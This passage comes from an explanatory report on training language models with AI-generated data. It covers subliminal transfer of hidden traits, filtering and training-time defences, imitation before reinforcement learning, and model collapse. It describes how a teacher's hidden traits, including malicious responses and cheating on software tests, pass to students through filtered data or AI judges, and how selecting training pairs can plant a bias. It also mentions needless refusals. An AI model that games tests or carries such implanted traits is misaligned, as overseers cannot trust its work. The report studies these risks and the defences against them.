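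Feng and colleagues dispute the explanation. Nief and colleagues found that a medium-sized add-on transfers the trait best, but when Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each size, the smallest add-on transferred the most. With 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained (full fine-tuning). More distinct examples increased transfer, but full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more of them. Tang and colleagues observed transfer under full fine-tuning, but only in Pythia-160M.

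Transfer can therefore happen without LoRA, but LoRA makes it much easier. A large developer that trains all of a model's weights gets some protection, but loses part of it by using far more data than these experiments did.

### Teachers with a different base model

The original study found transfer mainly when the teacher and student were the same model, such as two copies of GPT-4.1. Several later experiments support this. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) calls shared starting weights a strict prerequisite in its version of the digit experiment. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for cats, dogs and tigers transfer between OLMo and Qwen, and found no transfer in either direction. After training on numbers from an OLMo teacher that preferred cats, the Qwen student named cats 1.2% of the time, slightly less than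 the 2.0% before training.

Tang and colleagues looked for smaller effects with many more runs. They paired models that shared some parts of their history but not others. For each student, they trained a matched control on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table shows how often a student's preference was stronger than that of every control, and the typical gain in those runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
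|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same weights before pretraining, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different weights before pretraining, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row contains more successes than chance would produce, so a shared base model isn't necessary, but the gap between the first row and the others is very large. The second row doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because models that start pretraining with the same weights have different weights by the end. The models are small, and Tang and colleagues often had to train the Pythia students for so long that their general language ability suffered. The cross-model figures are therefore a poor guide to how much would transfer in normal use.

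Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models. The studies differ on whether transfer through numbers between unrelated models is zero or just small, and a test with three animals could easily miss a small effect.

The advantage of a shared base model disappeared when Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with on-policy distillation, where the teacher supplies probabilities instead of text. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the student's preference increased more with the unrelated teacher than with a teacher built on the student's own base model.

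Part of that signal is visible in the teacher's probabilities but not in its text. The teacher gives slightly higher probabilities to words such as "bear" throughout, and the student is trained on those probabilities even when the word never appears in the text. Tang and colleagues tested a variant that used only the teacher's ten or so most likely tokens, and removed the animal names from the comparison. Almost nothing then transferred from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M, though some transfer remained between copies of the same model. Closed models rarely expose these probabilities, so the result applies mainly to companies that distil from their own models or from open ones.

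### Filtering as a defence

A filter can fail because the text contains no visible sign of the trait, as with the owl preference passed on through numbers, or because it misses signs that are there. Feng and colleagues describe an example of the second problem, called phantom transfer. A teacher model with a hidden preference for, say, the United Kingdom answers ordinary instructions. Rules remove any answer that mentions the country, and a language model given the target removes answers with even subtle signs of the preference. The student still acquires the preference, even if it comes from a different model family. Later investigators found traces in the filtered text that people and AI judges could often identify, which probably explains how the preference crosses between families. A better filter might catch those traces.

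Rewriting the training text doesn't reliably prevent a model from inheriting hidden traits either. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that a trait can survive faithful paraphrasing, and can even pass through text whose meaning contradicts the trait.

The filter can also introduce a trait. In logit-linear selection, another method that Feng and colleagues tested, the teacher writes nothing. It chooses from an existing set of prompts $p$, each with a preferred answer $r^+$ and a rejected answer $r^-$. The score for each pair is

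$$w=\log\frac{\pi(r^+\mid p,s)}{\pi(r^-\mid p,s)}-\log\frac{\pi(r^+\mid p)}{\pi(r^-\mid p)},$$

where $\pi$ is the teacher's probability and $s$ is a system prompt such as "You love owls." If the prompt raises the ratio of the two probabilities from 2 to 3, the score is $\ln(3/2)\approx0.41$. Researchers keep the pairs with the highest scores and train the student to prefer $r^+$ over $r^-$. The student can then acquire the bias although the teacher wrote none of the words, and Tang and colleagues note that this too works between model families.

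A corpus written entirely by people can still carry a preference from the model that selected it. Microsoft AI, for example, uses language models to decide which human text to keep. Its filters select for quality, so any effect is probably much weaker than that of logit-linear selection, which picks the examples that best fit a bias.

A model can also inherit a hidden trait from an AI judge. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge's hidden trait passed to a student model trained only on its own answers and the judge's scores. The researchers trained the student with GRPO, the kind of reinforcement learning that Microsoft AI uses. The transfer stopped when they removed only the difference between the scores of judges with and without the trait. A developer's model can therefore pick up a trait from the model that grades its answers, even if it never trains on an outside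 model's answers.

Since filters are unreliable, some researchers intervene during training. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and Fan (2026) limit how far the student can move in the direction associated with a trait. This cut the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of performance on the main task, but the developer has to know which trait to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a method that finds and blocks an unknown trait if the teacher expresses it consistently across tasks. The experiments tested only one model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen.

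General restraints on training have worked less well. Feng and colleagues found that penalising the student for moving away from its original weights often strengthened the transfer. They suggest that such penalties favour simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference may be a simpler way to reproduce its numbers than memorising them. In the digit experiment, Kitkana and Arora tried a penalty that started strong and later faded, but it only reduced the student's accuracy from 55% to 49%, so most of the unwanted skill still transferred.

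Testing the finished student for inherited traits is also difficult. Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that students sometimes acquire a trait similar to the teacher's instead of the same one. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers such as short stories. A developer who only asks about the trait directly could miss it.

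### Self-distillation and the human-only case

These findings create a problem for developers who reject third-party distillation but distil from their own models. Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 to copy three specialists built from the same base, which is much closer to the conditions of the theorem than copying a rival's model would be. If a specialist had learned to cheat on software tests, its correct solutions might still move the new model slightly towards its habits, even after Microsoft AI deleted every transcript that showed cheating. There is no evidence that this happened, and the specialists' long runs of reinforcement learning may have moved their weights far enough from the base to weaken the effect.

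Third-party distillation still has its own risks. Shimabucoro and colleagues found that visible habits changed more when the teacher was a different model, and those habits reflect another company's choices. A developer can inspect and retrain its own teacher, but can only test the answers of a closed commercial one. So although hidden traits pass more easily through self-distillation, the developer has a better chance of knowing what they are.

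Which company built the teacher is also a poor guide to whether it shares a base model with the student. Thomson Reuters built its model on Alibaba's Qwen, as many other developers do. If one of these developers trained its model on text from another company's, hidden traits could pass easily because both are built on Qwen, and the developer would know little about where those traits came from.

A large third-party dataset might transfer traits more strongly than these experiments suggest, if the weak effect between unrelated models grows with the number of examples. Feng and colleagues used about 26,000 short lists of numbers and saw strong transfer between copies of one model, whereas OpenThoughts 3 contains 1.2 million examples with long written reasoning.

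A developer worried about hidden traits could generate its training text with a model from a different base. The easiest way is to use another company's model, but a developer that follows a ban on third-party distillation would have to pretrain a second base model of its own.

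## Does imitation limit what later reinforcement learning can change?

A developer who finds an unwanted trait in a student model can try to train it away, usually with reinforcement learning. Microsoft AI claims that imitated abilities are too brittle for long runs of reinforcement learning, which implies that this retraining will work badly. If the claim is right, a model that first copies another model's reasoning should gain less from reinforcement learning than an identical model that copied nothing. Several teams have run versions of this comparison, mostly on small models and mathematics problems, and their results conflict.

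### Learning from a group of attempts

Under GRPO, the method that Microsoft AI adapted, a model attempts each problem several times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of 16 attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is right, it gets 3.87 and the others get −0.26. A right answer therefore changes the model more when it is rare. Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, so training reinforces the useless steps in a right answer along with the useful ones.

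When all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. If the model solves the problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of this is

$$p^{16}+(1-p)^{16}.$$

The table gives the result for several values of $p$, along with the figure for groups of 128, the size that Microsoft AI uses.

| Chance of solving the problem | Groups of 16 with no signal | Groups of 128 with no signal |
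|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.003% | practically none |
| 10% | 19% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 85% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 88% |

Generating a group with no signal takes as much energy as generating a useful one, and generation uses most of the energy in post-training. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter, 2026) cites an estimate that generation used 87% of the energy spent on post-training one open reasoning model, OLMo 3 32B Think.

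Imitation can stall this process by making a useful method rare. Suppose a model's usual method always fails on a certain problem, but in 10% of attempts it tries an unusual method that works half the time. It then solves the problem in 5% of attempts, and 56% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. If training on many traces that all use the usual method cuts its use of the unusual one to 0.2% of attempts, its success rate falls to 0.1%, and only 1.6% of groups contain a success. The model may still be able to use the unusual method, but reinforcement learning has about one thirty-fifth as many chances to reinforce it.

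Microsoft AI's filters would make such a problem even harder to recover. Its system first makes 16 attempts and continues to 128 only if between 5% and 80% of them succeed. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time passes this check about 15% of the time. The model then needs 13 right answers out of 128 to reach the 10% minimum described earlier, but it can expect only one or two. In practice, the model won't train on that problem until it has improved by training on others.

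Imitation can also help later reinforcement learning. If a model never solves a problem, reinforcement learning has no successes to reinforce, and training the model to copy a trace that contains the missing method may produce the first ones. The net effect therefore depends on whether imitation adds more workable methods than it displaces.

### Copying the model's own earlier attempts

Microsoft AI has faced this trade-off directly, because its own training combined imitation with reinforcement learning. It used self-distillation to restart collapsed runs, carry progress over to newer base models, and move from a plain text prompt to the model's chat format. Each time, it fine-tuned a mid-trained checkpoint on saved attempts, then resumed reinforcement learning. It could also discard attempts that showed cheating. In the science and competitive programming run, performance kept rising after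 several of these restarts, so imitation did not prevent further improvement, at least when the model copied itself.

Microsoft AI found that about a million traces were enough to match the teacher. Much larger sets added little and risked making the model's output too narrow for it to explore much when reinforcement learning resumed. Traces from very early checkpoints made the model noticeably worse, and it needed many training steps to recover. Traces from a range of strong checkpoints led to better results after reinforcement learning resumed than traces from the final checkpoint alone, and Microsoft AI suggests this is because the mixture preserved more variety.

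Microsoft AI reports that, for a fixed number of tokens, adding more problems helped more than adding more traces per problem, and picking traces at random worked better than picking the shortest. Including traces with wrong answers made little difference, which suggests that the model mainly copies a way of reasoning. Microsoft AI doesn't give the scores behind these findings, so it is hard to judge the size of the effects.

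It also used a high rate of dropout, randomly switching off 15% of the network during training. This increased the model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, and improved the reinforcement learning that followed.

Reinforcement learning can evidently reduce entropy, and with it a model's range of alternatives, even if the model has never copied a trace. To prevent this, Microsoft AI aimed to hold average entropy at 0.3, roughly the uncertainty of a choice between one token at 91% and another at 9%. GRPO limits how far training can raise the probability of a rewarded token before the model generates new attempts. Microsoft AI set this limit at 2.5 times the old probability but let it rise to as much as 5 times when entropy fell below the target. A token that started at 1% could then reach 5% instead of 2.5%, which gave rare alternatives a better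 chance of becoming common.

Tiwari and colleagues saved a teacher's attempts throughout its reinforcement learning and trained students from several model families on them. Plain copying of this archive worked less well than copying new answers from the final teacher. This need not contradict Microsoft AI's result on mixing checkpoints, because the archive included the early attempts that Microsoft AI found harmful, and the students had no further reinforcement learning in which greater variety could have helped. Both results are consistent with leaving out the early attempts and mixing the later ones if more reinforcement learning will follow.

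### Experiments in which copying did harm

Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *SFT or RL?*, tested Microsoft's prediction on models that answer questions about images. To make the traces, GPT-4o described each image and DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model, worked from the description. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 25,000 of these traces and then trained it with GRPO. The resulting model averaged 19.8 on six reasoning tests, compared with 32.5 for the same model trained with GRPO alone. For a version that had not yet learned to follow instructions, the average was 25.7 with fine-tuning before GRPO and 30.7 with GRPO alone.

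A 3-billion-parameter model trained to imitate 10,000 traces started reinforcement learning with an average reward of about 0.20, compared with 0.05 for a model that imitated none. Its progress then appeared to stall, and it finished at only about 0.35, while the other model reached 0.5. Imitating even 5,000 traces lowered final test results by an average of 13.5%.

These results may not apply directly to MAI-Thinking-1, for several reasons. Copying 25,000 traces had already cut the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 31.8 to 21.6, so reinforcement learning had to recover that loss before it could improve on the original model. The teacher had never seen the images, so its traces may have taught the students to reason without using the images properly. Chen and colleagues also selected traces that small Qwen models predicted poorly, because they believed harder examples teach more. Finally,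 their direct GRPO runs lasted 49 steps, whereas Microsoft AI's claim concerns runs of thousands of steps.

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, used text-only mathematics, which avoided the problem with images. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, varying the traces the models learned to imitate before GRPO. The Llama models imitated traces from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, so their training was third-party distillation.

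Repeating the same traces did the most harm. A 12-billion-parameter Mistral model kept improving through four epochs of imitation, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped rising after two. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored worse after reinforcement learning the longer it had trained on imitation, although imitation had raised its score beforehand. When new traces were added instead, the Mistral model improved both before and after reinforcement learning, while the Qwen3 model's final score stayed about the same. A little repetition could still help, since two epochs on half the examples usually beat one epoch on all of them.

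Models learned quickly from the shortest traces but finished well behind models that had copied traces of random length. Microsoft AI's finding about the shortest traces is consistent with this.

An average score before reinforcement learning can hide the loss of alternatives. Two models could both score 25%, one by solving each problem in a quarter of its attempts and the other by always solving a quarter of the problems and never solving the rest. With groups of 16 attempts per problem, about 99% of the first model's groups would contain both successes and failures and so provide a training signal, while none of the second model's would. Pass@64, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 64 attempts, distinguishes them, at nearly 100% for the first and 25% for the second.

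Kang and colleagues found that pass@64 predicted the outcome of reinforcement learning much better than the ordinary score did. When they varied which traces the Mistral model copied, the final ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking by pass@64 and 0.70 with the ranking by ordinary score. A developer can therefore use pass@64 to check whether a distilled model still has room to improve before starting a long run.

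### Distilled models that kept improving

Imitation does not always prevent later reinforcement learning from changing a model. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to copy R1's reasoning traces, without reinforcement learning, and released it. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, a paper on the OpenThoughts datasets, compares this model with two that other developers made by training it further with reinforcement learning.

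| Test (score in %) | DeepSeek's distilled model | AceReason-7B | Skywork-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 38.0 | 50.7 | 47.3 |
| HMMT 2025, competition mathematics | 25.0 | 33.3 | 32.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, later problems | 34.5 | 44.3 | 43.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 12.4 | 10.9 | 10.7 |
| Average of 12 tests | 42.9 | 52.9 | 51.6 |

Gains of 9 to 10 points show that a model distilled from another developer's model can still learn a great deal from reinforcement learning. It might have learned more without distillation, but the comparison can't settle this because it includes no Qwen model given the same reinforcement learning without distillation. *ProRL* (2025), which describes a long run from a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, also lacks an undistilled model for comparison. It argues that prolonged training extends what a model can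 solve, though Kang and colleagues describe it as unsettled whether GRPO finds new solutions or mainly makes existing ones more frequent.

These are all gains in ability, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on R1 and its distilled versions, describes a test closer to steerability. During reinforcement learning, the distilled 7-billion-parameter model increasingly mixed languages in its reasoning. When DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, the model's language stayed consistent, its mathematics score held up, and its coding score fell slightly. MAI-Thinking-1, which had started without copied reasoning, developed the same habit, and Microsoft AI used a similar reward to control it. For this one habit, similar rewards worked on both a distilled model and one that had learned to reason from scratch.

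Comparisons of 32-billion-parameter models are harder to interpret. DeepSeek found that training a Qwen model of this size on R1's traces worked better than applying reinforcement learning to it directly. In Alibaba's tests, however, that distilled model scored lower than QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had trained with reinforcement learning. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists scores of 72.6 for the distilled model and 79.5 for QwQ-32B on AIME 2024, and 31.3 and 68.3 on Multi-IF, which tests instruction following over several turns and in several languages.

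A distilled model can still follow instructions well. In the same table, Qwen3-14B, which Alibaba distilled from larger Qwen3 models, scored 74.8 on Multi-IF with fewer than half as many parameters as DeepSeek's model. The second gap therefore doesn't show that imitation by itself makes a model hard to steer. DeepSeek's model may have scored poorly because of what it copied, or because it had no later training to correct the weakness.

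Sometimes a model needs examples to copy before reinforcement learning can work well. *TRACE* (2026) describes agents that investigate a problem and must identify all of its causes. Reinforcement learning alone raised a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model's score from 0.159 to 0.434. Supervised fine-tuning alone raised it to 0.637, and adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning raised it to 0.757. Claude Opus 5, which was only prompted, scored 0.686. Reinforcement learning alone did worse partly because only 68% of the resulting model's decisions were in a form that the program could read, compared with 100% for both fine-tuned models. The model can't earn a reward for an attempt that the program can't read, even if its reasoning is good.

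DeepSeek made a similar compromise with R1. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that R1's forerunner, R1-Zero, learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek alternated between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. One fine-tuning stage used about 800,000 examples, close to the million traces that Microsoft AI found sufficient, and many of these examples were selected from the model's own output.

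A developer can also use a teacher's traces in reinforcement learning without training the student to copy them in full. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) used teacher traces for 128 problems to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Copying the whole traces improved the model's average score by 3.0 points. Two other methods showed the student part of a solution as a hint, rewarded it for finishing the problem, and gradually removed the help. These improved the score by 9.0 and 10.5 points. The copying run was a weak baseline because it made up to 50 passes over a very small set and had no reinforcement learning afterwards, but the experiment still shows that the same traces can have very different effects depending on how they are used.

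*PIVOT* (2026) found that giving a student model the opening of a teacher's solution as a hint brought only limited gains, even when the solution was correct. A student that learns to continue from a good opening doesn't necessarily learn to write one. Rewards improved when the researchers also trained the student to produce the opening, which is a small, targeted use of imitation.

### Distillation on the student's own attempts

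On-policy distillation, in which a teacher assesses every token of the student's own attempt, combines parts of both approaches. In the form that Lambert derives, each token $a_t$ gets its own advantage,

$$A_t=\ln q(a_t)-\ln p(a_t),$$

where $q$ is the teacher's probability for that token and $p$ the student's. In the earlier example about a cup of tea, the teacher gives *tea* 0.7 and the student gives it 0.4, so a student that writes *tea* gets $\ln(0.7/0.4)\approx+0.56$. If it writes *coffee* or *milk*, which it considers twice as likely as the teacher does, it gets −0.69.

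A teacher's feedback provides far more information than a single reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, measures the difference in bits. A reward for a right or wrong answer carries at most one bit about the whole attempt, and only about 0.08 bits on average when the model succeeds 1% of the time. The information in a teacher's feedback grows with the number of tokens. The feedback is also available when all 16 attempts fail, so it can still guide a student towards a useful method the student has lost.

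The drawback is that the student is trained only to match the teacher. The advantage, averaged over the student's own choices, is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, or −0.192 in the example. It rises to zero when the student matches the teacher, and then training stops. Reinforcement learning that targets a correct answer can continue past that point.

Alibaba compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on a teacher model's output. On-policy distillation raised the model's score on AIME 2024 to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning reached 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU-hours, about ten times as many. On-policy distillation also improved pass@64, while reinforcement learning did not. This suggests that the student learned new ways to solve problems from the teacher's probabilities, whereas reinforcement learning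 made it better at using the ones it already had.

The comparison leaves out the cost of training the teacher, which had no better model to copy. It also covers only one reinforcement learning run, and the model might have surpassed the teacher if that run had continued. The result is useful to a company that wants a family of smaller models, but less relevant to Microsoft's goal of continuing to improve its best model.

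Several developers now use on-policy distillation to merge specialist models into one, which Microsoft AI did with plain copying. Lambert names DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash as examples. The student's loss is a weighted sum of its divergence from each specialist. The weights depend on the prompt, so a mathematics specialist can carry the most weight on a mathematics problem.

The variant in which only the teacher receives a hint can also correct specific habits. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, used it to build its Composer 2.5 model from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. According to Lambert, a judge checked the model's attempts for common faults and inserted a hint at each one it found. Cursor thus assumed it could still correct specific behaviors in a model another company had developed, but Lambert gives no figures for how well this worked.

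### Origin, amount and mismatch

When imitation limits later reinforcement learning, there are at least three possible causes: an AI wrote the traces, the student copied them too much, or the traces were too unlike what the student would have written. Microsoft's rule against third-party distillation addresses all three, so we can't tell from MAI-Thinking-1's success which of them matters.

There is little evidence that the damage occurs because the traces are AI-written. Microsoft AI's self-distillation traces were also AI-written, and its model kept improving. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, the student model gained over three times as much from the same AI-written traces when it used them as hints. But neither Chen and colleagues nor Kang and colleagues trained a comparison model on human-written reasoning, so their experiments can't show whether human traces would have done less damage.

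The evidence that too much copying is harmful is stronger. Kang and colleagues kept the source of the traces fixed and found that extra epochs reduced the benefit of reinforcement learning, and Microsoft AI saw a similar risk with very large sets of its own model's traces. Limiting the number of traces is only one way to preserve exploration. Dropout helped without changing the traces, and what the student learns from each trace also matters. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) trained agents to predict both the demonstrated actions and the environment's responses, such as a command's output. These agents kept more entropy during reinforcement learning than agents trained on the same demonstrations to predict only actions, and a 4-billion-parameter agent also scored 4.2 points higher on an unfamiliar code-editing test.

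The evidence on mismatch is mixed. Tiwari and colleagues tested it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour a right answer over a wrong one. When the answers came from a teacher's saved attempts, DPO improved strong student models but made weaker ones collapse. The researchers link the result to how little probability the students assigned to the right answers. A short stage of imitation on the easiest problems beforehand made such answers more probable and the later training more stable, and DPO then matched ordinary distillation on average.

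A teacher may also suit a student better when both come from the same model family. Tiwari and colleagues found that a teacher's ranking of its own answers agreed most with the rankings of students from its own family, Qwen3, and least with that of a small Gemma model. The OpenThoughts team got better results from QwQ-32B as a teacher than from DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored higher on the tests. Their student, like QwQ-32B, was a Qwen model, which is one possible explanation. Kang and colleagues' experiments provide a counterexample, since the shortest traces were closer to the student's own writing but led to worse final results. However, those traces were also simpler, so the student may have had less to learn from them.

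If mismatch between teacher and student matters, Microsoft has some reason to prefer its own model's traces to a rival's. As with hidden traits, though, the company that made the teacher is only a rough guide to how well the teacher's traces fit the student. A developer that builds its student on Alibaba's Qwen might find that traces from Alibaba's models are more natural for the student than traces from one of the developer's own older models.

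To separate the three causes, a developer could train copies of one base model to imitate traces, with a different source for each copy: people, an earlier version of the model, and another developer's model. The developer would match the sets for length, number of training passes and the probability the base model assigns to them, then give every copy the same reinforcement learning for thousands of steps. Besides measuring test scores, it would have to reward a change in behavior, such as using a new format or dropping needless refusals, and record how quickly each copy adapted. The human traces would be the hardest part, because at 8,000 tokens each, the typical length in OpenThoughts 3, solutions to just 1,000 problems would run to about 6 million words.

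## Does AI-generated data narrow the range of answers a model can give?

Training a model to copy too many traces can make a useful method too rare for reinforcement learning to find. It can also make the finished model harder to steer with a prompt. An instruction only raises the probability of behaviour the model could already produce, so it works badly if training has pushed that probability close to zero.

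Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much harder a narrower model is to steer. Suppose a user wants replies in an unusual style and shows the model examples, each three times as likely under that style as under the model's usual one. If the model initially gives the style a 10% chance, the odds are 1 to 9, and two examples make them even. Reaching at least even odds takes seven examples if the initial chance is 0.1%, and 13 if it is one in a million. If it were exactly zero, no number of examples would be enough. Language models almost never give a token a probability of exactly zero, so narrowing a model makes it gradually harder to steer.

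Supporters of human data have two reasons to blame AI-written text for narrowing the range of answers a model gives. In theory, models trained repeatedly on model output lose rare content, an effect called model collapse. The second reason is that models from different companies already give strikingly similar answers.

### A normal distribution fitted to its own samples

The simplest case of model collapse needs only a bell curve. Take a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, draw $n$ samples $x_i$, and fit a new normal distribution to them, using their mean $\bar x$ and their average squared distance from it. The samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one:

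$$\sum_{i}(x_i-\bar x)^2=\sum_{i}(x_i-\mu)^2-n(\bar x-\mu)^2.$$

On average, the first term on the right is $n\sigma^2$. The second is $\sigma^2$, because the mean of $n$ samples has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Dividing the difference by $n$ gives the expected variance of the new distribution,

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2]=\left(1-\frac1n\right)\sigma^2.$$

If each round starts from the distribution fitted in the previous one, the expected variance shrinks by the same factor each time. With $n=100$, the expected variance is 99% of the original after one round, about 61% after 50 and less than 1% after 500.

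Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ keeps the average variance from shrinking but doesn't prevent collapse. The variance still rises in some rounds and falls in others, and a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original. The variance therefore drifts towards zero in nearly every run, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average up. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved that with a fixed sample size the variance converges to zero with probability 1.

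They also describe how individual items, such as words or facts, disappear, starting with the rarest. An item with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000. If it doesn't appear, a model that exactly reproduces the frequencies in that sample can never generate it.

These losses come from small samples, and with a trillion tokens the factor $1-1/n$ is practically 1. The way a developer generates the text can matter much more. Sampling at a temperature below 1, a common way to avoid odd outputs, raises every probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to sum to 1. At a temperature of 0.7, the teacher's probabilities for *tea*, *coffee* and *milk* in the earlier example change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.81, 0.14 and 0.05. If a student learns the new probabilities and generates text at the same temperature, *milk*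 falls to 0.017, however large the samples are.

### Discarding or keeping the original text

Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse famous with an experiment on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, then had it read each block of 64 tokens and write the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next generation on that dataset and repeated the process. In one version they discarded the original articles, and in another they kept a random 10% of them in every generation.

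Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The model trained on the real articles had a perplexity of 34. Later generations trained without any of the original text did worse, though they still learned part of the task. Those trained with 10% of the original text did only slightly worse. In later generations, more of the outputs were text the first model was very likely to produce, but some were text it would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

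Shumailov and colleagues' design made narrowing likely because they generated the text with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of sampling one. Rare wordings therefore had little chance of surviving even the first round. In practice, few developers would discard all their human text between models.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested that last assumption in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* by training sequences of language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, each from scratch. When each model's output replaced the previous training data, the loss on held-out text rose with every generation. When they added the output to all the earlier data, the loss stayed level or fell. Extra data explains only part of the difference, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when the dataset grew but consisted entirely of the latest model's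 output.

They also proved a bound for linear regression. Each round fits a linear model with $d$ inputs, uses it to label $T$ examples, and adds fresh noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the labels. Earlier researchers had shown that if the new labels replace the old ones, the expected error after $k$ rounds is

$$E_{\text{replace}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\,k.$$

If the developer keeps all the data, it is

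$$E_{\text{keep}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{i^2}\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

After 50 rounds, the error is 50 times its first-round value in the first case and 1.63 times in the second. The error grows less in the second case because the $i$-th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the data when it arrives, so its noise moves the fit $1/i$ as much as the first batch's noise did and adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error. The sum of these terms is finite, so the total error stays bounded however many rounds follow.

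The language experiments are limited evidence about human data because their "real" text was TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote. A bounded error also doesn't guarantee that all the variety survives. In a similar test with a small image model, keeping the original face photographs preserved major differences such as gender, but the model seemed to stop producing details such as glasses.

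### Small synthetic fractions, filters and rival definitions

Keeping the human text may not be enough if the developer wants to keep improving the model by adding data. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) found that when as little as 1% of a training set is synthetic, making the whole set larger can stop helping. Larger models sometimes made the problem worse. Their theory concerns regression, but estimating an average is a simpler case that shows how this can happen. If 1% of $N$ examples come from a source whose average is off by half a standard deviation, they bias the estimate by 0.005 standard deviations, however large $N$ becomes. Random error is larger than this bias until $N$ reaches about 40,000, after which more data of the same kind helps little.

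This is compatible with the bound from Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who asked whether error keeps growing over many generations, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether it keeps falling as one dataset grows. A floor on the error may not matter in practice, since it may be lower than the error developers can reach anyway. At the scales they tested, Kang and colleagues saw no such deterioration in their mixtures of rephrased and web text, though their textbook mixtures showed signs of it. *A Tale of Tails*, also by Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), treats collapse as a change in the scaling law, which can include the loss of skills a model would have learned from human data.

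Developers can also check synthetic data before using it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses a verifier that keeps a synthetic answer only if it is close enough to the verifier's expected answer. The remaining error comes mainly from random variation and from the verifier, and more synthetic examples reduce only the first. A program that checks the answer to a sum adds almost no verifier error. An AI judge of short stories could add a lot, because it may reject good stories that differ from the expected kind.

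Researchers often disagree about whether a model has collapsed because they define collapse differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, and the loss of rare content. One image generator's error doubled over five generations and then levelled off. Its developers called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the same graph supported the view that keeping data avoids collapse.

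Even the theorem about the normal distribution mixes two effects, a shrinking variance and a drifting mean. It states that the fitted distribution moves ever further from the original, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this happens because the mean drifts away in small random steps each round, not because the variance shrinks.

They conclude that a catastrophic decline is unlikely, because developers add synthetic text to human text and filter both. They expect models to lose some rare content, but can't say how much or how soon. This loss matters most for steerability, and it may not show up in an average error.

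Most of this theory concerns models that learn from their own predecessors. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that few researchers have studied the long-term effects of models learning from one another, as happens in third-party distillation.

### Similar answers from different models

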